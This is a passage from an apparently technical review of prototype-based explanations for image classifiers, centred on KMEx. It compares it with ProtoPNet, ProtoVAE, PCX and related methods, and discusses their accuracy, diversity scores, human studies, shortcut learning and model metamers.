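With $\delta=0.5$, a prototype of the correct class can move by up to 22% of its distance to the patch, and a prototype of another class by slightly less than 18%. ProtoPNet uses ten prototypes per class, so the two highest scores must be at least 16.2 apart. No choice of $\delta$ lowers this requirement below $20\log2\approx13.9$, however little the prototypes move. By comparison, the match between two woodpecker heads in the paper's worked example adds 6.5 to a score. The last assumption doesn't quite fit the training procedure, because at the first projection, similarity to another class's prototype still lowers a class's score, with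 a weight of −0.5.

The theorem supports the idea that short moves are safe for confident predictions, but it probably applies to few images in practice. ProtoPNet keeps the moves short by training the encoder to place patches near prototypes. KMEx doesn't change the encoder, so it can't rely on the moves being short.

The best evidence that real images can replace centroids on a large scale comes from Wang and colleagues, whose networks classify by the nearest centroid from the start of training. They trained a ResNet50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through the data) with ordinary centroids. They then replaced each centroid with its closest training image and trained for 10 more epochs, using the images' current embeddings as prototypes. This network reached 76.37% accuracy, compared with 76.49% for one that kept its centroids and 76.20% for an ordinary ResNet50.

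A loss of 0.12 points is negligible, and in the final model the pictures and the prototypes coincide. But the encoder had 10 epochs to adapt to the chosen images, so the result doesn't measure the loss from the swap alone. In KMEx, where the encoder stays fixed, the loss could be larger.

Opinions differ on whether projection is worth a possible loss of accuracy. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) accepts that risk because projection gives the model real images to refer to. In *ProtoVAE*, Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2022) reported that, with small encoders, ProtoPNet reached 67.8% on CIFAR-10 and 58.7% on QuickDraw, compared with 83.9% and 86.7% for an ordinary classifier. They attributed these losses to a shortage of good class representatives among the training images. This can't be a general limit, since ProtoPNet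 with a ResNet34 later beat KMEx on SVHN.

Some newer models skip projection. *ProtoSolo* (2025) drops it because the abrupt change to the prototypes harms performance. *ComFe* (Mannix, Hodgkinson and Bondell, 2024) learns prototypes freely and illustrates them with the closest parts of training images. It notes that PIP-Net, another part-prototype model, had also moved away from fixing prototypes to training patches. Skipping projection makes these models more flexible, but their prototypes again differ from the images used to show them.

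### Decoding the prototype

The other way to close the gap is to generate an image from the prototype itself instead of substituting a training image. ProtoVAE trains an encoder and a decoder together, so that the decoder learns to reconstruct each image from its embedding. The decoder can then turn a prototype into an image in the same way.

Gautam and colleagues developed ProtoVAE partly in response to methods that show the nearest training images. They called those images an "ersatz" for concepts that one can't display directly, and said such methods were only approximately transparent. All four KMEx researchers had worked on ProtoVAE, and in the KMEx paper they use nearest training images themselves, again describing them as an approximation. Their new argument is that k-means keeps its prototypes in distribution.

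A decoded prototype can show what a group of images has in common. In ProtoVAE's decoded prototypes of CelebA faces, hair and skin colour are sharp while the varied backgrounds are blurred. A real photograph has a sharp background too, which a viewer may mistake for part of the prototype. *Prototype selection for interpretable classification* (2012) compared k-means centroids of handwritten digits with prototypes chosen from the real images. The centroids were blurrier and less varied because each averaged many samples.

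Blur is harder to interpret in complex photographs. ProtoVAE's prototypes for CIFAR-10 were blurred, which Gautam and colleagues attributed to the variety within each class. They suggested using more prototypes, and acknowledged that the pictures can only be as good as the decoder. ProtoPNet had avoided decoders because an earlier prototype network failed to produce realistic pictures from natural images. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) warns that an average of embeddings may not correspond to any realistic image, a problem that even a good decoder might not solve.

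Blanchard, Ducottet and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoGMVAE*, found that ProtoVAE's prototypes can also be badly placed. They trained models to tell odd digits from even ones, with unequal numbers of each digit and 20 prototypes in total. Most of ProtoVAE's decoded prototypes were abstract shapes, and nearly all the test images were closest to the same few prototypes.

Their own model fits a mixture of Gaussians to the embeddings during training and uses the centres as prototypes, which resembles the aim of KMEx. It classifies an image by the probability that the image belongs to each Gaussian. In the odd-and-even experiment, its prototypes clearly covered all ten digits. The table compares the two models on standard tasks, where the error is the mean squared pixel difference between an image and its decoded prototype.

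| Dataset | ProtoVAE accuracy (%) | ProtoGMVAE accuracy (%) | ProtoVAE error | ProtoGMVAE error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.4 | 99.1 | 0.0086 | 0.0041 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.9 | 91.6 | 0.0076 | 0.0023 |
| SVHN | 92.2 | 90.0 | 0.0031 | 0.0027 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.6 | 82.0 | 0.0042 | 0.0031 |

ProtoGMVAE's pictures are closer to the images on every dataset, but its accuracy is up to 2.6 points lower. However, a low squared error doesn't guarantee a clear picture, because squared error favours blurry averages, which is also why k-means uses means.

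One advantage of decoders is that they often make it visible when a prototype is out of distribution. A viewer who sees an abstract shape among the digits knows that something is wrong. A nearest-image search would have shown a clean digit for each of the same prototypes.

KMEx has no decoder, but one could train a decoder on its fixed embeddings. A classifier's encoder can discard details that don't help separate the classes, so the decoder would have to fill in some missing details. A viewer couldn't easily tell these from the details the encoder had kept.

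### Showing several images and their distances

Showing several real images reduces the risk that a viewer mistakes one photograph's peculiarities for features of the prototype. The average of ten randomly chosen images is closer to the centroid than the single nearest image is, because their individual differences largely cancel out. In the 512-dimensional Gaussian, the average is about $22.6/\sqrt{10}\approx7$ from the centroid, while the nearest image is about 20 away.

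Ma and colleagues describe a case where this matters. ProtoPNet recognised a male ruby-throated hummingbird partly through a prototype whose picture showed a red throat, the feature birdwatchers use to tell the male from the female. In their version of the model, the matching prototype had several pictures, which suggested that it stood more broadly for the grey head and its transition to a white breast, with red or grey on the throat.

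A user study also tested whether several pictures help people understand the model. Participants saw ten test images, each with explanations for the model's two most likely classes, and had to choose the class the model had predicted. People who saw several pictures per prototype were right 62.1% of the time. Those who saw ProtoPNet's single pictures were right 51.5% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing.

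The improvement is modest, and the number of images may not explain all of it, because the two groups saw explanations from different models with different prototypes. A cleaner test would use one trained KMEx model and vary only the number of images shown.

Their experiments also show that prototypes with no images nearby can still contribute to a model's accuracy. In one model with 202 of their ball-shaped prototypes, every ball contained training patches when the starting radius was 5.0. With a starting radius of 4.0, only about 61 did, and removing the others reduced accuracy from 85.4% to 81.5%, even after retraining the last layer.

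The choice of images affects how coherent a prototype looks. *Prototypes of the Mind* (2026) illustrates each prototype with images that activate it strongly. An optional step groups the candidates by similarity in CLIP and keeps 20 that share a visual concept. This filtering makes the concept easier to name, but it can also make a mixed prototype look coherent by removing the images that don't fit.

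For KMEx, it would be more informative to show the medoid, a few random members of the cluster and one member far from the centroid. The far member resembles a criticism, which *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) defines as an example that the prototypes represent poorly. If the far member looks like a different kind of bird, the cluster is probably too broad for one prototype.

A distance printed beside each picture needs a scale, because a raw number such as 0.56 means little by itself. Dividing it by the cluster's radius $r$ gives a ratio between 0 and 1 for the medoid:

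| Example | Radius $r$ | Distance to the picture | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four woodpeckers | 2.33 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Class A, with images at −2.5, −2 and 4.5 | 3.19 | 2.00 | 0.63 |
| Gaussian cloud in 512 dimensions | 22.6 | 20 | 0.88 |
| Ring of eight images | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A ratio near 0 means the image almost coincides with the centroid. A ratio near 1 means it is hardly closer to the centroid than the other cluster members, so another image from the cluster would have served about as well. The ratio measures distances in the encoder's embedding space, which may not match what people see as similar.

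The ratio can't show whether a particular prediction agrees with the pictures. KMEx could check this by comparing the predicted class of each new image with the class of its nearest picture, and alert the viewer when they differ.

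## What can the pictures show about what a model has learned?

People mainly use the nearest training images to look for subgroups within a class, signs that a model relies on the background, and mistakes in the model or its data. The images are good for spotting possible cases, but confirming them usually takes more evidence, such as labels for the rest of the cluster or a measure of how much a feature affects the prediction.

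### Subgroups within a class

The most systematic test of KMEx's pictures uses CelebA, a set of face photographs labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the person wears glasses or a hat. Gautam and colleagues trained models with different numbers of prototypes to tell male faces from female ones, then gave each prototype the attributes of its nearest training image. They counted how many of the 40 attributes the pictures covered. They also calculated how strongly each pair of attributes correlates among the pictures, and averaged the absolute differences from the same correlations in the training set.

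The experiments compared KMEx on a ResNet34 with FLINT, ProtoPNet and ProtoVAE. They also tested a version of each of those three models in which k-means centroids replace its own prototypes.

ProtoPNet covered 32 attributes with 12 prototypes, and adding more prototypes didn't increase that. FLINT covered fewer attributes at both ends of the range and seemed unstable with many prototypes. With k-means centroids, every model covered more attributes as the number of prototypes grew. ProtoPNet's correlations were furthest from the training set's, while those for KMEx and ProtoVAE came steadily closer as prototypes were added. FLINT improved the most on both measures with the switch to k-means.

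However, centroids have no attribute labels, so this test takes the attributes from the pictures. It therefore measures the images shown rather than the centroids. If the nearest image happens to show a hat, the test counts hats as covered, even if hats have no effect on the encoder's output.

Random photographs would also do fairly well. If 5% of faces have some attribute, the probability that at least one of 40 random photographs has it is $1-0.95^{40}\approx 87\%$. Correlations between attributes would also be more accurate with more photographs. For two unrelated attributes, the correlation in a random sample is off by about 0.27 on average with 10 photographs and 0.13 with 40. Gautam and colleagues report no comparison with random images, so it is unclear how much of KMEx's success comes from where its centroids lie.

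ProtoPNet's plateau is more informative, because random images would keep adding rare attributes. It probably plateaued because its additional prototypes were matched to the same pictures or to very similar faces, which would fit its high share of ghosted prototypes.

One could check whether a centroid stands for a subgroup by counting how many of all the members of its cluster share an attribute, such as wearing a hat. If 60% of the cluster wear hats but only 5% of the class do, the encoder has grouped images by hats or by something that usually comes with them.

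Looking at many members of a cluster can also reveal a subgroup that a model handles badly, which would not be visible in a single picture. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) describes how researchers looked at 50 images from each of three k-means clusters of CelebA images, for a model that recognises blond hair. One cluster contained unusual images, for example with strange lighting, on which errors were understandable. Another contained many blond men, along with blond women who had short or tied-back hair or a larger chin. The model did poorly on these images even though the hair was clearly blond, so the researchers marked the cluster for retraining.

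### Reliance on the background

Gautam and colleagues used a version of KMEx that clusters grid positions instead of whole images. For ten bird species from CUB-200, they drew each prototype as a red rectangle on its closest training image. Some rectangles landed on the background, which the researchers took as a sign that the model had learned to use background cues.

The pictures don't show that the original classifier used the background. Many grid positions show only sky, water or leaves, so with ten prototypes per species, some centroids would probably fall on background even if the classifier gave it no weight. The rectangles do show that the encoder represents backgrounds separately from birds, and the new model also uses the backgrounds in the vote across positions.

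ProtoPNet also has background prototypes. Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) found them for birds and everyday objects in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*. Three of the ten prototypes for snowmobiles showed background. They also created images of simple 3D shapes, where each class had its own combination of three shapes. All the prototypes of one class focused on the background, yet the model's accuracy was high.

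This is puzzling if each rectangle shows everything that affects the encoder's output at that position, because the class depends on the shapes. A possible explanation is that the output depends on a much larger area of the image than the rectangle covers. A position that seems to show only background can then carry information about a nearby shape.

For the original network, one can calculate how much each position contributes. The score for a class is an average over positions, so the lead of class $j$ over class $l$ splits into two parts:

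$$z\cdot(c_j-c_l)=\frac{1}{49}\sum_{r\in\text{bird}}h_r\cdot(c_j-c_l)+\frac{1}{49}\sum_{r\in\text{background}}h_r\cdot(c_j-c_l).$$

If the second part is close to zero for most photographs, the background positions have little direct influence on the choice between the two species. Boubekki and Clemmensen already compute something similar. Next to the region prototypes of a red-bellied woodpecker, they show a map of the importance of each region to the original classifier, based on

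$$\frac{h_r\cdot c_j}{\|c_j\|^2}.$$

This formula is computed for one class at a time, so a patch of sky that raises every species' score equally would look important without affecting the prediction.

Neither calculation settles the question, because a background position can carry information about the bird. A better test would be to paste each bird onto a background from a photograph of another species and count how often the network predicts that other species. Pasting birds onto other backgrounds from their own species would be a control, because the editing itself might confuse the network. One could also cover the bird completely. Guessing among 200 species is right about 0.5% of the time, so a much higher accuracy would show that the network can use the background.

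### Structure that a model's own prototypes miss

Replacing a self-explainable model's own prototypes with k-means centroids can also reveal whether the model has learned more than those prototypes show.

Gautam and colleagues measure the variety of a set of prototypes with a diversity score. Let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity between prototypes $i$ and $j$ according to the model's own measure. For $n$ prototypes, the score is

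$$\text{diversity score}=\frac{1}{n\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(-\sum_{j=1}^{n}w_{ij}\log w_{ij}\Big),\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k}e^{s_{ik}}}.$$

Despite the name, lower is better. The score is near 0 if each prototype is similar only to itself, and 1 if each prototype is equally similar to all of them. The table compares two models' own prototypes with k-means centroids of the same embeddings:

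| Dataset | FLINT, own | FLINT, k-means | ProtoPNet, own | ProtoPNet, k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| SVHN | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| STL-10 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| QuickDraw | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| CelebA | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

ProtoVAE's scores were already about 0.014 and hardly changed. KMEx on a ResNet34 scored 0.000 on every dataset except CelebA, where it scored 0.026.

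FLINT improved greatly when k-means centroids replaced its prototypes. The prototypes were barely distinguishable under FLINT's own measure, while the centroids were much more distinct. Gautam and colleagues conclude that FLINT's embeddings have far more potential for global explanations than its prototypes use, and the CelebA attributes support this conclusion.

ProtoPNet's score got worse on five datasets, stayed about the same on CelebA and improved only on STL-10. The pictures lead to a different conclusion. On MNIST, the score worsened from 0.17 to 0.34, but ProtoPNet's prototypes for several digits had looked alike, and Gautam and colleagues found that k-means "drastically improves" their variety.

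Judging the pictures is informal, but the score is unreliable for such comparisons because it depends on the scale of the embeddings. Suppose there are 50 prototypes, each at distance $d$ from all the others, and similarity is minus the distance, as in KMEx. The score is 0.39 for $d=5$ and 0.006 for $d=10$. Doubling the length of every embedding would therefore make the prototypes look far more diverse without changing any picture.

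Gautam and colleagues say that the score can serve only as an internal evaluation, and that judging the prototypes further requires an external criterion. The attributes in CelebA provide one. K-means does better by this criterion for ProtoPNet too, since its centroids kept adding attributes while ProtoPNet's own prototypes stopped at 32.

### Errors and unusual images

When KMEx misclassifies an image, it also shows the picture for the wrong class's prototype. Gautam and colleagues compared test images from six datasets with the pictures of their nearest prototypes, and found that the misclassified images looked very similar to pictures from other classes. They judged this by eye and didn't count how often it happened, but the comparison is still useful for sorting errors. If the two images look alike, the mistake is easy to understand. If they don't, either the picture represents its prototype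 badly or the encoder responds to something the viewer hasn't noticed.

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues developed a more detailed way to examine unusual predictions in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*. Their method, Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), clusters the reasons for predictions instead of the embeddings:

1. For every training image of a class, trace the class score back through the network to find how much each channel of a chosen layer contributed. Each channel counts as a concept, such as "feather" or "water".
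2. Fit a mixture of Gaussians to these lists of contributions. The means are the prototypes, and the closest training images are their pictures.
3. For a new image, calculate how likely its contributions are under the mixture for the predicted class. A low likelihood marks the prediction as unusual.
4. Subtract the nearest prototype from the new image's contributions to see which concepts the prediction used more or less than normal.

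In one example, a network correctly recognised a flamingo, but the colour red accounted for only 1.3% of the contributions, compared with 4.3% for the prototype. The network had relied more than usual on the water.

#### How well PCX finds unusual predictions

In one test, Dreyer and colleagues used groups of related animals from ImageNet, such as terriers or snakes. They treated eight species or breeds from a group as known and five others from the same group as outliers. With three networks, PCX separated the two sets with an AUC of 71% to 83%. When they used the average activation of each channel instead of its contribution, the AUC fell to between 56% and 61%.

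This comparison matters for KMEx because its embeddings are also average activations. An embedding reflects what the encoder detected in an image, whether or not the prediction depended on it. But the gap may be smaller for KMEx, because these figures are averages over many layers and KMEx uses the later ones, which did better.

The clustering method mattered less. Dreyer and colleagues also tried k-means with Euclidean distance on the contributions, which lowered the AUC by about 2 points for two of the networks and 5 points for the third.

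A second test used images from unrelated datasets. Dreyer and colleagues gave PCX one prototype per class and measured either an image's likelihood or its Euclidean distance to the prototype. They compared these measures with three standard detectors: the highest class probability, the energy score (which combines the scores of all classes) and the Mahalanobis distance. The table gives the average AUC in per cent for models trained on each dataset.

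| Method | CUB-200 | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 92.0 | 85.5 | 95.9 |
| Energy score | 87.4 | 89.5 | 99.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 80.8 | 64.7 | 84.3 |
| PCX, Euclidean distance | 97.1 | 80.9 | 98.8 |
| PCX, likelihood | 98.0 | 87.2 | 99.1 |

PCX did best on CUB-200, while the energy score was slightly better on the other two. The CUB-200 result is for easy cases, though, because Dreyer and colleagues left out ImageNet's birds. Unfamiliar birds can be much harder to detect. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on 150 of the 200 bird species and used the distance to the nearest prototype to detect unfamiliar images. The AUC was 95.8% for images of house numbers but only 69.1% for the other 50 species.

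#### Mistakes in the data and the model

A person can find some labelling errors in a training set just by looking at the images closest to each prototype. In ImageNet, Dreyer and colleagues found prototypes that showed tigers in the class "tiger cat", buses among railway passenger cars, and leopard lacewing butterflies among lacewings, which are a different kind of insect.

More prototypes can reveal more. With one prototype for fireboats, the pictures showed boats spraying water. With several, boats that weren't spraying appeared too.

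Pictures alone were not enough to show that a network relied on the wrong feature. For the class "carton", the most important concept of the prototype was a Chinese watermark that covered many of the photographs. Another group of training images showed cats sitting in cartons. A viewer could see the cats, but only the contributions showed that the network used them as evidence for a carton. A nearest training image from KMEx could have led a viewer to suspect that the network relied on such features, but could not have confirmed it.

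A prototype can also make a flawed prediction look normal. One network classified a blurry image from an unrelated dataset as a "Windsor tie", and PCX classed it as an ordinary example. Many training photographs of these ties were low-resolution, so the network had learned to associate blur with the class, and blur was also important to the prototype. Being close to a prototype only means that a prediction resembles what the network usually does, which may be wrong.

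### Medical images and foundation models

Interest in prototypes is growing quickly in medicine. Le and colleagues counted 42 studies of prototype learning in medical imaging from 2023, 79 from 2024 and 129 from 2025. But they left out methods that only compare images with a fixed collection of embeddings after training. That rule would probably exclude KMEx, so the survey provides little evidence about how well KMEx works on medical images.

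KMEx suits the way researchers now build medical classifiers. They often take a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data, and leave its encoder unchanged, so KMEx could use that encoder directly. *DDxBasis* (2026) notes that such encoders transfer well to medical classification, and that DINOv3, which learned only from natural images, beats specialised medical encoders on several tasks. But the encoder wouldn't have been trained to separate the diagnoses, so k-means might group images by scanner or body position instead.

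*Multi-Depth Concept Extraction for Post-Hoc Vision Encoder Explanation* (Boubekki, Fadel and Mair, 2024) applies k-means to unchanged encoders, including a DINOv2 model. The clusters divide each image into regions, as in Boubekki and Clemmensen's later work. In a CelebA portrait, three clusters were enough to separate the woman's hair from the flowers around her. In a chest X-ray analysed with a ResNet50, both lungs fell into the same cluster even though they are apart and mirror each other.

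To test whether the clusters retained useful information, a new classifier was trained only on the share of each image that belonged to each cluster. With the last two blocks of a ResNet50, its accuracy was 66.0% on CUB-200, compared with 56.8% for the original network, and 89.5% on STL-10, compared with 87.6%. So the clusters preserved a lot of information about the classes. But these results don't show which clusters the original network relied on, because the new classifier could weigh them differently.

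*Tell me why* (2025) presents ProtoFM, which trains prototypes on top of a foundation model to turn it into a self-explainable classifier. The paper reports competitive accuracy and better explanations than other prototype models, and suggests adding text to clarify what the prototypes mean.

In pathology, researchers have inspected a model and then changed it. *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to find concepts in very large microscope images of tissue. In prototypical representations of these concepts, the researchers recognised glandular structures and cell features, but also artefacts. For prostate cancer, they removed the concepts that corresponded to spurious signals and retrained the model.

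Deciding what counts as spurious requires medical knowledge. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) warns that unusual behaviour by a model can be rare but clinically valid. An odd picture among the prototypes might show a scanner artefact or an uncommon form of the disease that the model should keep recognising. The paper therefore recommends that experts inspect such cases before anyone corrects the model.

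## What can the pictures not show?

A nearest training image is a real photograph, so a viewer can describe everything in it. But the photograph doesn't show which of those things brought its embedding close to the prototype, what other images would be embedded in the same place, or whether the original network relied on the same evidence.

Most research on these limits concerns part-prototype models such as ProtoPNet, so only some of the findings apply to the whole-image prototypes of KMEx. Elhadri and colleagues reviewed 53 papers on part-prototype models from 2019 to 2025 and concluded that the main open problem is the quality and number of the prototypes. Similarity scores are also hard to interpret, because a high score could come from colour, shape or something else. Researchers have not agreed on how to evaluate the explanations, and they rarely test them with domain experts on real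 tasks because of the cost.

### Which feature matters?

Showing several pictures per prototype helps a viewer work out which feature matters, but only if the pictures differ. If every bird in a cluster is red, crested and sitting on a branch, the viewer can't tell which of these features matters, however many pictures are shown.

The alternative is to change one property of an image and see whether the similarity drops. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, did this with a ProtoPNet trained on the birds of CUB-200. They altered each photograph in five ways:

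- hue, by shifting the colours
- saturation, by mixing the photograph with a grey version of itself
- contrast, by mixing it with a uniform grey
- shape, by bending it along horizontal and vertical waves
- texture, by smoothing away fine detail

Let $g_k$ be the similarity between a prototype and photograph $k$, and $\hat g_{i,k}$ the similarity after alteration $i$. The importance of the property for that photograph is the drop $g_k-\hat g_{i,k}$. For the prototype as a whole, Nauta and colleagues averaged the drops over all training photographs, with more weight on photographs that match the prototype well:

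$$\phi_i=\frac{\sum_k g_k\,(g_k-\hat g_{i,k})}{\sum_k g_k}.$$

The average is weighted because altering a photograph that lacks the prototype's feature reveals little about the prototype. Suppose a change of hue lowers the similarity from 4 to 2 in one photograph and leaves it at 1 in another. The weighted importance is 1.6, while a plain average would give 1. A stronger alteration would also make any property look more important, so the researchers tuned all five alterations to move the training embeddings by the same average distance.

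Some of the results contradict what a viewer would guess from the pictures. Hue mattered most for one prototype, although its picture showed webbed feet, which suggests shape. The test photographs of other species that matched this prototype best showed red feet. Hue mattered little for another prototype whose picture showed a red eye, and its best matches had dark and light stripes around the eye. Across all 2,000 prototypes, the importance of hue, shape and texture varied widely, while saturation and contrast usually had only a moderate effect.

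These examples are more convincing than the statistical check in the paper. Nauta and colleagues compared importance scores from training and test photographs and reported no significant difference, but they cited extremely small p-values, which in such a test indicate a difference. They acknowledge that the alterations can overlap, since smoothing a bird's texture may slightly change its outline.

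The method should work for KMEx too, because it only needs a measure of similarity, but raw distances would be misleading. If an alteration moves an embedding from $z$ to $z+\delta$, its squared distance to a prototype $p$ changes by

$$2\,\delta\cdot(z-p)+\|\delta\|^2.$$

The second term is positive for any alteration that moves the embedding. If $\delta$ points in a random direction in 512 dimensions, this term is typically larger than the first once the embedding moves more than about 9% of its distance to the prototype. Almost any strong alteration would then seem important.

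Comparing two prototypes solves this. The lead of $p$ over a prototype $q$ from another class is $\|z-q\|^2-\|z-p\|^2$, and the alteration changes it by

$$2\,\delta\cdot(p-q).$$

This is zero unless the embedding moves along the line between the two prototypes. If both species are red, hue may not matter for telling them apart, even though red is the first thing a viewer notices in both pictures.

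Elhadri and colleagues also recommend controlled changes of this kind. They are more cautious about captions from a vision-language model, because a caption describes what that model detects in the picture, which may have nothing to do with the classifier. They also list LucidPPN (2025) as a remedy. It learns colour separately from shape and texture, but this requires a new kind of training, which KMEx is designed to avoid.

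### Do images that are close together look alike?

Prototype explanations assume that images have similar embeddings if and only if they look similar to people. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested both directions of this assumption on ProtoPNets trained on CUB-200 and found that neither held.

#### Crafted noise

For the first half, they started with photographs in which the network had matched a prototype to a sensible place, such as a bird's-head prototype to the head of the bird in the photograph. They then searched for faint noise that would move the match elsewhere, such as to the stomach. The noise could change each colour value by at most 8 of 255 levels, which people can hardly see.

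In a test with 200 correctly classified photographs per network, they tried to move each of the five strongest matches to an arbitrary place. At least one match moved in 99.5% of the photographs with a ResNet-18 and in 93.0% with a ResNet-34. In their examples, the networks still classified the noisy bird photographs correctly, so the prediction alone did not show that the explanation had become absurd.

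Adversarial training, which adds this kind of noise to the training images, reduced the success rates to 34.0% and 27.0%. It also reduced accuracy from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%.

This experiment applies only partly to KMEx. KMEx's prototypes represent whole images, so noise can't shift the location of a match, but it might move an embedding from one prototype to another of the same class, which would change the picture shown without changing the prediction. Few people have a reason to sabotage an explanation, so the experiment shows that the assumption can fail but not how often it does in ordinary use.

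#### Compressed photographs

The second experiment is more worrying because the problem it tests could arise by accident. JPEG is a common image format that saves space by discarding detail. Hoffmann and colleagues applied strong JPEG compression to the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen species and left those of the other 100 unchanged. They then tested the networks on photographs with the same 100 species compressed and on the original photographs. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

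| Network | Same compression as in training | Original photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2 | 44.8 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1 | 46.1 |
| VGG-19 | 81.1 | 49.6 |

The overall figures understate the drop in accuracy on the affected species, because only half of the species were affected. If both halves were equally easy at first, accuracy on the affected half must have fallen to between about 9% and 18%. The networks had learned to recognise those species largely by the compression marks in their images.

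KMEx would probably have the same problem, since it keeps the encoder that learned to detect the marks. Every embedding in an affected cluster would reflect them, as would the centroid. The nearest training image would contain them too, but a viewer would just see an ordinary bird. Looking at more images from the cluster wouldn't help, because they all have the same marks.

The problem has a good remedy if someone suspects it. When Hoffmann and colleagues gave every training photograph a 50% chance of compression, whatever its species, accuracy was between 75% and 78% on both kinds of test photographs. The similarity scores also became more stable, although not completely. But nobody would have known from the pictures to look for compression.

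#### Human judgements

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, asked people whether prototypes resemble the image regions they match. They trained six part-prototype models on images of birds, cars and a small set of cats, dogs, foxes and wolves. They also included ACE, which clusters image segments into visual concepts. The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and had to pass a qualification test.

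The participants did three tasks:

1. They judged whether the highlighted part of a prototype's picture showed a relevant, identifying part of the object.
2. They saw two pairs of images, each with a prototype and the region it matched in a test image. They marked one pair, both or neither as similar.
3. They saw a test image with its ten strongest prototypes and guessed which class the model had predicted.

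The table shows how often they accepted a prototype, judged a match to be similar and guessed the prediction correctly, in per cent.

| Model | Prototype acceptable | Match looks similar | Prediction guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 | 92.9 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 | 96.0 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 | 48.8 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 | 89.9 |
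| ACE | 53.3 | 30.6 | not tested |
| SPARROW | 51.8 | 36.7 | 85.4 |

The contrast is sharpest for TesNet. People found nearly all of its prototypes acceptable on their own, but judged fewer than half of its matches to be similar. A clear picture of a prototype is therefore weak evidence that a person would understand the comparison.

The high scores in the last column don't contradict this, because participants could often guess the prediction without looking at the pictures. They saw each prototype's class number and a confidence level next to it, so they could count the class numbers. ProtoPool's prototypes each belong to several classes, which makes counting harder, and people did much worse with it.

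The similarity scores may be somewhat too low. The instructions first asked participants to select the pair whose regions were closer to each other, so some may have marked only the better of two similar pairs. Even so, all seven methods scored below 50%.

These figures may not carry over to KMEx. Two photographs of whole birds from the same species share many obvious features, so people would probably call them similar more often than they would two small patches. ACE is the method in the study most similar to KMEx, because its pairs were two members of the same cluster, and it scored lowest. But its clusters contain image segments from an unsupervised search.

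A fair test of KMEx would show people a new photograph and two pictures from its predicted class, one for the nearest prototype and one for another prototype. If people can't pick the nearest prototype's picture more than half the time, they learn nothing from the choice of picture beyond the class.

Davoodi and colleagues found that TesNet still reached about 88% accuracy with only one prototype for each of seven animal classes, although the prototypes bore little resemblance to the regions they matched. A classifier of this kind only needs the right prototype to be closer to the input than the wrong ones, so it can be accurate even if all of them are far away. This is likely to apply to KMEx too.

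### What other images have the same embedding?

Vision scientists call stimuli "metamers" when they differ physically but look identical to people, such as two mixtures of light that produce the same yellow. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) describes the equivalent for neural networks. A model metamer is an image that produces the same activations as a reference image at a chosen layer but has different content.

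A simple count shows why an encoder leaves so much room for metamers. A ResNet34 turns 150,528 numbers into 512. A small change $\varepsilon$ to the image changes the embedding by approximately $J\varepsilon$, where $J$ is a matrix with 512 rows and 150,528 columns. The equation

$$J\varepsilon=0$$

therefore has at least $150{,}528-512=150{,}016$ independent solutions. Each is a direction in which one can change the image slightly while the embedding stays practically the same.

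To see what metamers look like, Feather and colleagues (2023) optimised images until their activations matched those of a real photograph. According to the summary in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), they did this for more than a dozen vision networks and asked people to sort the images into 16 object classes. People could still recognise some metamers from early layers, but those from deep layers looked like noise, and people did little better than chance. Of several changes to training, adversarial training did the most to make metamers recognisable, but people still recognised them less well than the networks did.

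The 2025 work on ensembles again found that people couldn't recognise metamers from the late layers of single networks. But when the researchers optimised an image to match a photograph in several networks at once, it could look natural and recognisable. This suggests that many of the strange images that match a photograph in one network don't match it in others.

These findings, unlike those from the experiments on patches, apply directly to whole-image prototypes, because KMEx uses the output of a deep layer. If a noise-like image has the same embedding as a photograph of a woodpecker, the two are at the same distance from every prototype. KMEx would give both images the same prediction and show the same picture to explain it. A search of the training set can't reveal this, because it returns only photographs that someone chose to include.

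An image optimised to match the centroid exactly would be closer to the prototype than any training image, but it might look like noise.

I think the pictures are a sensible guide to familiar data. If no camera will ever produce metamers, they may never affect the predictions of a model that only receives ordinary photographs. I find the pictures a less convincing guide to unfamiliar data, because real photographs can also share an embedding region, as the dogs did with the cats in the network that had never seen a dog. A user can look for such cases by running a large, varied collection of outside photographs through the encoder and inspecting those that land closest to each prototype.

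### Where in the image is the evidence?

Part-prototype models usually mark the relevant part of each picture with a rectangle or a heat map. To draw it, they enlarge a grid that holds the prototype's similarity to each position until it is the size of the image. This assumes that each position reflects only the pixels beneath it, but in a deep network it may depend on the entire image.

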